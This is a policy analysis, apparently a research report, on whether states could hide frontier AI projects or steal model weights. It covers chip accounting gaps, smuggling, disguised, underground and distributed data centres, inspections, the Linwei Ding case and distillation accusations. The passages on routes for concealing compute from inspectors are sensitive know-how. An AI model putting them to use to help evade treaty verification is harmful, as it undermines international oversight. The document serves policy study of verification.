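The main weakness of chip accounting is the stock of chips that companies bought before anyone kept a register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unexplained, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

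That limit is too high to be very reassuring. A million chips as powerful as H100s would have almost as much computing power as Colossus 2. One government is unlikely to hold them all secretly, since many small buyers probably account for much of the gap. But a state could also use chips owned by a company in the accounts, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is.

US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China have not prevented large-scale smuggling. In a report summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Isabel Juniewicz estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Her median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing capacity and more than six times the largest size in the table above.

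Chip smuggling is good evidence against relying on today's export controls, but weaker evidence that a future treaty would fail. Smugglers exploited resale markets, where nobody was tracking chips from the factory onwards. Many of the smuggled chips may also be in ordinary commercial data centres that intelligence agencies already know about.

### Inspectors and informants

Unlike satellites, inspectors can count the chips in a building, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody removes the chips. But they have to know which building to visit. Inspecting every medium-sized data centre would mean hundreds or thousands of visits, some to sites that run classified government networks.

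A treaty could let inspectors demand access to a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members this right, and the host country cannot refuse. No country has ever used the right (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). It may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how a powerful state would respond to such a demand.

Informants can reveal where a hidden project is located. Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, cash rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. He cites the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues say such programmes are simple and ready to use, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews with staff have a similar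 weakness because they depend on catching people in a lie.

A government can use spies without another country's consent, but according to Baker and colleagues, third parties find it hard to check secret intelligence. A government that accused another of cheating might have to choose between protecting its source and convincing its allies.

The Soviet programme is a discouraging precedent for detecting secret projects, because the West had no known agent in its closed cities before the first test, and a hidden data centre would need far fewer workers. However, Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance frontier AI, so an intelligence agency could watch for well-known researchers disappearing, much as Flerov noticed the missing physics papers. Tracking researchers will become less useful if AI systems take over most of the research.

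### Factories, tunnels and the seabed

All these estimates become less reliable when the builder is trying to hide the project. Teague and colleagues assessed underwater data centres and concluded that disguised industrial buildings and underground halls were both more likely ways to break a treaty.

An existing industrial site already has buildings, deliveries and a workforce, so an AI project there makes fewer visible changes. Soviet engineers benefited from the same effect when they put centrifuges in old diffusion halls. The main drawback is that the site was designed for something else. Its power supply and cooling limit how many chips it can hold, and expanding them means adding the equipment that analysts look for.

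An underground hall hides the computers from satellites, but the builder has to excavate it first. Geophysical sensors can detect underground construction, although they may not reveal its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be close to the site. They are therefore better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

Heat is a bigger problem for an underground data centre than it was for Iran's centrifuge plant at Fordow. Fordow released at most 170 kilowatts of heat. A hall with 100,000 H100s would release 130 megawatts, more than 700 times as much, and all of it would have to reach the surface.

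The sea cools underwater data centres easily and hides them well once they are running, but repairs are extremely difficult. Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100 chips and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half-hour. Engineers often fix such faults by hand, for example by cleaning or reconnecting a cable.

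A builder could install spare equipment instead of making repairs, but this would add considerable cost and delay. The project would also need pressure vessels, heavy power cables and specialised ships. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables needed. Teague and colleagues think observers would most likely discover the project during construction or maintenance.

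### Many sites instead of one

Developers usually train a large model in one data centre, or in a few linked by very fast connections. If they could train it across many distant sites, an outsider looking for the project would have to find much smaller buildings.

Scher and Thiergart illustrate this by dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres. Each would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes and less than the smallest data centre Clymer's program could find. They suppose that the split makes the training run 30 per cent more expensive, a hypothetical figure that gives a sense of what a government might have to accept. Epoch AI's estimates for the large campuses imply a cost of $38 million per megawatt, so 130 megawatts of computing would cost about $5 billion. Another 30 per cent would be $1.5 billion, less than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft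 together spend on capital projects in a day.

Training a model across separate sites is becoming technically easier. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes a Google DeepMind method called Streaming DiLoCo, which cuts the network capacity needed for such training by a factor of about 100. DeepMind reported similar quality to ordinary training for models with billions of parameters. The method may not work as well for frontier models, which are much larger.

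Distributed training across the 20 sites would still require 100,000 chips in total, so an accurate register would reveal the shortfall however widely the builder scattered them. Each site would also need its own staff, deliveries and network connections, giving informants more chances to notice something. Spreading out mainly makes a project harder to detect from satellite images and power records, which is largely why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips.

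### How much could go missing?

There are few published estimates of how much a state could hide. One comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* imagines a deal to slow AI development. The group estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States obtaining "unambiguous evidence of violation". A commenter quotes this estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group.

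The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries carry out their plans competently. The group's median for the secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Colossus 2 has now, but the scenario is set in a future with far more chips. If 1.5 million is at most 1.4 per cent of the world's total, that total must be at least 107 million (1.5 million / 0.014), over five times the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten report.

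It is unclear whether, or how far, these numbers account for detection. The range describes what China could acquire without being clearly caught, but one of the scenario's authors says in the same discussion that the median is "before accounting for detection". Neither number is a probability that the project would be found or an estimate of how long it would take to find. According to the post, members of the group also had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The estimate is best read as an informed guess that a competent state could hide a large number of chips but only a small share of the world's total.

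### What the two sides disagree about

The case that concealment is implausible depends on the assumption that a secret project has to match the leading developers. It would then need around a million H100-equivalents and more than a gigawatt of power, and would have to keep buying new chips from a handful of closely watched suppliers. Thousands of builders would know where the campus was. A government could hardly hide a site of that size, though it might still conceal what the site was used for.

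A determined state might be able to hide a smaller project. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A state also has advantages that a company lacks, including military land, secret budgets and the power to punish informants. This argument is convincing if the state already has the chips, but much weaker if it would have to acquire 100,000 of them after monitoring began.

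The same hidden site could therefore be a serious threat under one treaty and almost irrelevant under another, depending on how much computation a violation requires. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At the speed assumed in the table, 8 × 10^18 operations a second, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the lowest limit in about 35 hours but would need about four years to reach the highest.

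Research needs even less computing capacity than training. Scher cites a finding that developers created about half of the technical innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to test which of its ideas work at scale.

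The other disagreement is about how well governments can track chips. If they could account for nearly every chip, a state would struggle to assemble 100,000 in secret, whatever kind of building it used. The untraced and smuggled chips show that governments are not close to this yet. Monitoring the factories would stop the hidden stock from growing, but would not recover chips that had already disappeared. More efficient algorithms could then make those chips more dangerous each year.

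## What could a spy take from an AI company?

A state that cannot hide a large training run could try to steal the result of someone else's. AI companies hold four things a rival might want: model weights, training methods, designs for chips and data centres, and knowledge of what a new model can do. Some are much easier to use than others, and some lose their value within months.

### Weights and drawings

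Even a very large model's weights are portable. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* calls the largest open language model ever. Its weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. At one byte per parameter, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive.

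A thief needs only chips and ordinary software to use stolen weights. A model of Kimi K3's size takes up 2,800 gigabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 35 H100s to hold the model, and a few more for the text it was working on. The container of 100 chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would take 200 years to repeat the training of Grok 4, but it could run a stolen model almost at once.

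Even with Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its plants and make the plutonium, whereas copied weights are a finished product. However, one container could serve only a limited number of users, so a state that wanted the model for its whole army or economy would need many chips.

Weights also go out of date much faster than a bomb design. The American design of 1945 still made a good weapon in 1949. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by July Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten it on several tests, including programming, according to The Insider. Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights that month. A stolen copy of GPT-5.5 would therefore have lost much of its value within about three months, because anyone would soon be able to download a comparable model, and a thief who wanted to keep up would have to steal a newer one.

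### Methods, designs and results

Training methods are harder to define than a model's weights. They include code, data choices, experiment records and the experience of the people who ran the experiments. A thief needs chips, data and skilled staff to turn these methods into a model, but a good method can improve several generations of models, so it may stay useful for longer than any one set of weights. Records of failures could be especially valuable, as Fuchs's warning about the plutonium gun was, because they would save a rival from repeating an expensive mistake.

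A method loses value once other developers publish it or discover it themselves. This may happen quickly because, as Scher points out, much of the research needs only a handful of chips.

Chip and data-centre designs are the closest equivalent to Fuchs's drawings. They consist of blueprints, specifications and control software. A thief would still have to get the hardware made, which is difficult because one Taiwanese company manufactures almost all advanced chips. New chips come out roughly every year or two, so designs age, but an older American design could still help a country that cannot buy the latest chips.

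Knowledge of what a company has achieved may fit in a sentence, such as "the new method works". A rival needs no equipment to use it in deciding where to spend its money. The knowledge loses most of its value when the company releases the model, as the secret of the atomic bomb's existence did when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI company was a theft of designs. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another, Zhisuan.

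The documents covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department does not mention any model weights. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers. He also circulated a Zhisuan document about Google's system that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes from the indictment.

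In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found no sign that Ding had meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. He said the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

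On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison and ordered him to pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittal and Ding is appealing against his conviction. His lawyers argued at trial that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

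The American government still treats the case as a matter between states. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up investor) and three related firms. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do" with stolen trade secrets, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

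The comparison with Fuchs is therefore weaker than it looks. Fuchs gave his material directly to Soviet intelligence, while the court found only that Ding had stolen for his own business. There is also little sign that the theft helped anyone much. Ding's company, Zhisuan, developed a software platform for training AI models, and his lawyers say it no longer operates. Even with complete blueprints for Google's chips, Zhisuan would have needed a factory to make them.

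### Learning from another model's answers

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is disputed when a company uses a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

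American accusations go back to at least 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people they believed to be connected to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026 Anthropic published specific numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September it accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports:

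| Company | Exchanges, February accusation | Exchanges, September accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million (June to July) |

The September numbers in the table add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all of these came from questions written to train a model. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own. It believes that Moonshot used those answers for training.

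The American government supported the companies. In April the White House accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Fable, a more advanced Anthropic model, to develop Kimi K3. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint warning, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

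### What the accused say

Most of the accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported an earlier accusation against Alibaba in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, the company had not answered questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

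The Chinese government has been much more outspoken. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September China's commerce ministry called the American warning groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. Calling distillation common defends the practice but does not settle whether the companies did it.

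There is independent evidence that some Chinese developers have used American models to train their own. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published by The Straits Times, reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to produce training material for their own. In another, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. These projects were public and far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes.

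The evidence for the secret campaigns comes mainly from the accusers. Anthropic says it traced the February accounts to each company with high confidence, but outsiders cannot check its records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Users noticed that Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude. This suggests distillation, but a model could also learn to do that from text on the public internet. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers found the evidence for distillation lacking.

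It is also uncertain how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Historians similarly disagree about how much the atomic spies helped Soviet physicists. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and a developer using it still needs its own model and the chips to train it.

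Distillation is not illegal in itself, but American officials have warned that some of this activity could be intellectual property theft. It leaves the victim with much more evidence than ordinary espionage does, because Anthropic handled every request and could count them. According to NDTV Profit, one person asked Moonshot's chatbot to analyse footage from hundreds of Chinese surveillance cameras, some outside military sites, and the request ended up with Anthropic.

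### How well do companies protect the weights?

The most widely used scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024, its researchers defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker each should usually stop. They gave a rough size for each attacker's operation:

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
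| SL1 | Amateur | One person for several days | up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people for several months | up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people for a year | up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years | up to $1 billion |

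In 2024 the RAND researchers thought that no company could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require government help. Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project was a top-priority operation. SL3 would not be enough against a state that wanted an AI model as badly.

Ding was an insider, the kind of attacker SL3 is meant to stop, and he copied documents for about a year. Google discovered the theft and reported it, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out, but by then he had already taken the documents. This is only indirect evidence about the security of model weights, which a company may guard more closely than its design documents.

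In 2026 companies and governments have talked mostly about protecting what models write. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic estimated from early evidence that its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent, but anonymous sources in the same report claimed that the distillers had moved on to OpenAI. The White House has promised to share information about such campaigns with American developers, but neither measure would stop someone from copying a model's weights.

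Neither the Ding case nor the distillation accusations involve stolen weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because other thefts may have gone undetected. The Army's security officers in the 1940s also judged their success by the cases they knew about.

### Would wartime secrecy suit an AI company?

Compartmentalisation might have limited what Ding could take. He was a software engineer, but the documents he took ranged from chip architecture to network cards. Under General Groves's rules, he would have seen only what his own job required.

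The rules did little to restrict a senior theorist like Fuchs. AI companies probably have many people in a similar position, because a researcher who wants to improve a model may need to know about its data, its code and the results of other teams' experiments.

Secrecy also slows the work down. If Leo Szilard's figure of 18 months is roughly right, compartmentalisation delayed the Americans by about as much time as spying saved the Soviets, though both numbers are open to dispute. An AI company can tolerate even less delay, since a competitor may catch up with its current model in a few months anyway.

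The Army's job was also easier in one respect, because it did not have to sell its product. An AI company has to load its weights onto machines that serve customers, often in data centres that other companies own. Anthropic uses chips at Colossus 2, which belongs to a developer of competing models. More organisations therefore have to help protect the weights.

Outsiders already struggle to measure unreleased AI models, and stricter secrecy would make it harder for researchers and regulators to notice a dangerous one. It could also stop employees from pointing out each other's mistakes, a problem Szilard complained about in the Manhattan Project.

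The best case for wartime security is therefore for protecting the weights, not the research. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them. Researchers can discuss almost any idea without being able to copy the weights. Some research methods would still leak when employees change jobs. But a rival with only the methods would have to train its own model, and the data centre needed for that is much harder to hide than a hard drive containing stolen weights.

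## Is AI development more like enriching uranium or writing software?

A large data centre is hard to hide, but the model it produces is a file that anyone with access can copy. People who study AI policy therefore disagree about what AI development resembles. Some compare it to enriching uranium, which governments have restricted for decades by controlling a few plants and materials. Others think it is closer to software, which tends to spread regardless of what governments want.

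### The case for uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the uranium comparison. The paper has 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They argue that AI needs data, algorithms and computing power, and that only computing power is easy to control. Data, algorithms and trained models are "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods", which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else.

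Computing power comes from physical chips, and the paper describes it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An outsider can find a large data centre, a supplier can refuse to sell to a particular buyer, and an inspector can count the chips. The supply chain is also unusually narrow. Some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

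An appendix compares uranium enrichment with AI development step by step. Mines and mills produce uranium that plants then enrich, and factories produce chips that developers then use to train models. The match is loose because uranium is processed, while chips do the processing. The appendix therefore likens a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. It calls the comparison imperfect but "encouraging", because governments have tracked nuclear material for decades and no terrorist has used a nuclear weapon. It acknowledges that North Korea built its weapons anyway, partly through smuggling networks.

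### The case for software

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, take the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think governments cannot limit for long how many people have powerful AI. Many organisations already publish their complete code, data and training methods. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training, and a rich state can easily afford even today's cost. Watching data centres would become "increasingly impractical as training costs decrease".

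*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argues that controls on nuclear weapons were costly but somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is "a physical bottleneck that is genuinely hard to get around". According to the essay, AI has no equivalent.

Their precedent is encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that every encryption product give officials a way in, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption method. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

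The two sides agree on more than their comparisons suggest. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and algorithms to erode controls on chips, and suggest the controls may do more to delay people's access to an ability than to prevent it. Kapoor and Narayanan call American export controls on chips a "modest intervention" that reasonable people can support. They mainly disagree about how long such controls would keep working and whether the delay would be worth the drawbacks.

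### Is there a physical bottleneck?

The most advanced AI models depend heavily on TSMC, which makes almost all advanced AI chips and dominates the packaging process that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten say no alternative can match TSMC's packaging on scale and yield. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

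The scale of chip smuggling into China is further evidence that chips are scarce there, because buyers would be unlikely to take the legal risk if they could do without them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a rich state can afford a training run, but its money is of limited use if suppliers are forbidden to sell to it.

Chips are harder to control than uranium in one respect, because a bomb uses up its uranium, whereas a chip can train one model after another for years. A government that loses track of 10,000 chips therefore loses track of every model they might train. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) thinks a wide spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible.

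### How much power would the same model need in three years?

Uranium enrichment has a stable link between input and output. With the same feed and tails, producing a kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium takes 211 separative work units (SWU) today, as it did in 1945. The amount of uranium in a bomb has changed only slowly. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms, and the IAEA now treats 25 kilograms as a significant quantity.

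In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, imagines a world where the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps falling. At first governments could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is much closer to this world than to the real one, where the amount needed has been stable.

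Researchers disagree about how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the computation needed for a given performance halved every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.83 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. The highest estimate that Barnett cites, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. The institute has proposed an international ban on large training runs.

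A different method has not settled how fast efficiency is improving. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of ability. The rates of improvement they estimated from this scale were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. One calculation in an appendix gave a range of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but they warn against relying on it.

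These differences matter a great deal after a few years. Suppose that training a certain model today takes a data centre with 1,000 megawatts of IT power, slightly more than Colossus 2 has. If the training always lasts the same time and r is the yearly improvement, then:

power after three years = 1,000 MW / r³

The last column of the table is also based on chips becoming 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, as Berg and Ho assumed in their estimate for a national project.

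| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Total after three years | Power needed, same chips | Power needed, better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 37 MW | 13 MW |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 MW | 1.7 MW |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 240 kW | 90 kW |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 kW | 1.7 kW |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 8,000 after three. At 3 times a year, repeating the training after three years would still take a site that satellites could probably find. At 6 times, the site would use less than 10 megawatts, the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. At 60 times, the training would need about as much power as an electric cooker.

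The highest figure, a 60-fold improvement each year, is hard to believe over three years. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. If the computation needed had fallen by a factor of 60 every year, somebody could have trained an equally good model in 2026 with about 10^20 operations, which would take a single H100 about a day and a half, and the result would have been widely reported. That rate may still describe particular abilities or short periods.

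Even the lower figures may exaggerate what a small project could do. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, two changes may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers adopted the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save proportionally more computation in larger training runs, so a secret project with a small cluster would benefit less from them than a frontier developer would.

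Enrichment has had one comparable jump in efficiency. Centrifuges use about 48 times less electricity than diffusion for the same separative work (2,400 / 50), and American analysts missed the centrifuges because they were looking for diffusion plants. If AI efficiency triples each year, developers would match that gain every three and a half years, or every 26 months if it rises sixfold each year. On either estimate, AI is clearly more like software than uranium in this respect.

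### DeepSeek's training costs

The Chinese company DeepSeek is often cited as proof that advanced AI has become cheap. In a technical report published in December 2024, DeepSeek said the final training of its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to meet American export rules for China. DeepSeek priced each chip-hour at $2, for a total of about $5.6 million.

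By these numbers, a skilled team could train a strong model in about two months (2.788 million GPU-hours / 2,048 GPUs = 1,361 hours, or 57 days). The cluster probably drew only 2 or 3 megawatts, and a site that size would be very hard to find in satellite images.

They do not show that anyone with $5.6 million could have done the same. The company's figure is a notional price for renting a cluster. It excludes salaries and, as the company stated, earlier research and experiments. Building a cluster costs much more. At the $38 million per megawatt implied by Epoch AI's estimates for today's largest campuses, even a 2-megawatt cluster would cost about $76 million.

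DeepSeek was also following companies that had already shown large language models could work, so it took less risk than they had. And it depended on Nvidia's chips. Its costs are good evidence that training a model gets cheaper after somebody else has done it, but little evidence of whether a state could do without the chip supply chain.

### Is a training run easier to detect than enrichment?

Uranium enrichment can be harder to detect than people who liken AI to it often assume. It was easy to detect when states used diffusion, but a centrifuge plant could make a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium in a year on about 30 kilowatts. A frontier training run may need at least 10,000 times as much power, so an outsider who looks only at electricity and heat is far more likely to find the AI project.

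Uranium is also easier to detect because it is radioactive. American laboratories learned about enrichment at Tomsk from traces of uranium on a fur hat, whereas training an AI model leaves no such residue on an engineer's clothes. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that smuggled chips are harder to find at a border than nuclear material, and that inspectors could not simply adopt the technical methods they use for uranium.

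Inspectors would need other ways to check what chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on informants, interviews and spies. The technical methods still need substantial development before inspectors could trust them to catch a determined cheat. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

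Koopmanschap and Barten examined which controls would fail first as dangerous models became cheaper to train. They think the search for hidden sites would fail first, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centres could keep working because inspectors would follow each chip individually. By one estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide exceed 100 kilowatts. Their analysis leaves out gaming chips and ordinary processors, which far more people own.

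### Four months behind

The software comparison is most convincing when it comes to copying. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, so a leaked design does limited damage by itself. Sastry and colleagues see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a model's weights, which lets someone with moderate expertise skip the training. Barnett doubts that a government could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

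Developers publish the weights of many good models, so nobody has to steal them. According to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, these open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. By comparison, the first Soviet nuclear test came four years after the first American one.

The four-month lag mostly measures how quickly a few well-equipped companies, such as Moonshot, catch up and choose to publish their models' weights. It does not show that a small group could have trained the same model. The lag could grow if these companies stopped publishing weights or could no longer get enough chips. Two models with equal scores on public tests may also differ in how well they do real work.

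While the lag stays this short, publication spreads new abilities much faster than more efficient training does. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a newcomer training the earlier example's 1,000-megawatt model four months later would still need about 550 megawatts (1,000 / 6^(1/3)). Even if they improve sixtyfold a year, it would need about 255. By then the newcomer could probably download a comparable model for free.

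### Where does the danger begin?

Uranium needs to be at least 20 per cent uranium-235 for a practical weapon, and inspectors can measure both the enrichment and the quantity. The requirements for a weapon barely change. Kapoor and Narayanan note that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear control system every few years.

AI has no agreed equivalent. The limits on training runs in proposed treaties differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues warn that small, specialised models could also have dangerous abilities. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without using more computation in training, by letting it work longer on each problem.

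Any limit would also go out of date. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^25 operations because a model trained with that much computation would be dangerous. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years to prevent an equally capable model from being trained. If they became 6 times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^22. Each reduction would bring more companies and laboratories under the treaty.

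Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. This broad definition is sensible if AI systems can speed up AI research, but it makes the line even harder to draw. He concludes that governments may be unable to tell when they have lost the chance to restrain AI, so he recommends a cautious limit. An opponent could use the same uncertainty to argue that any particular limit is arbitrary.

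### Which kind of enrichment?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating enrichment and AI development each as a single activity. Toner distinguishes two aims a government might have. It might want to control the most advanced models at any given time, which she calls a frontier target, or to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it.

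Reaching the frontier first, like enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, takes an enormous site and a great deal of electricity, and few organisations can afford it. If the computation used for the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly 3,000 times today's level by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Chips are improving much more slowly. If they become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, a training run of constant length will need about 3.6 times as much power every year (5 / 1.4). Developers could not sustain that growth for long, but for now it makes the leading projects easier to see.

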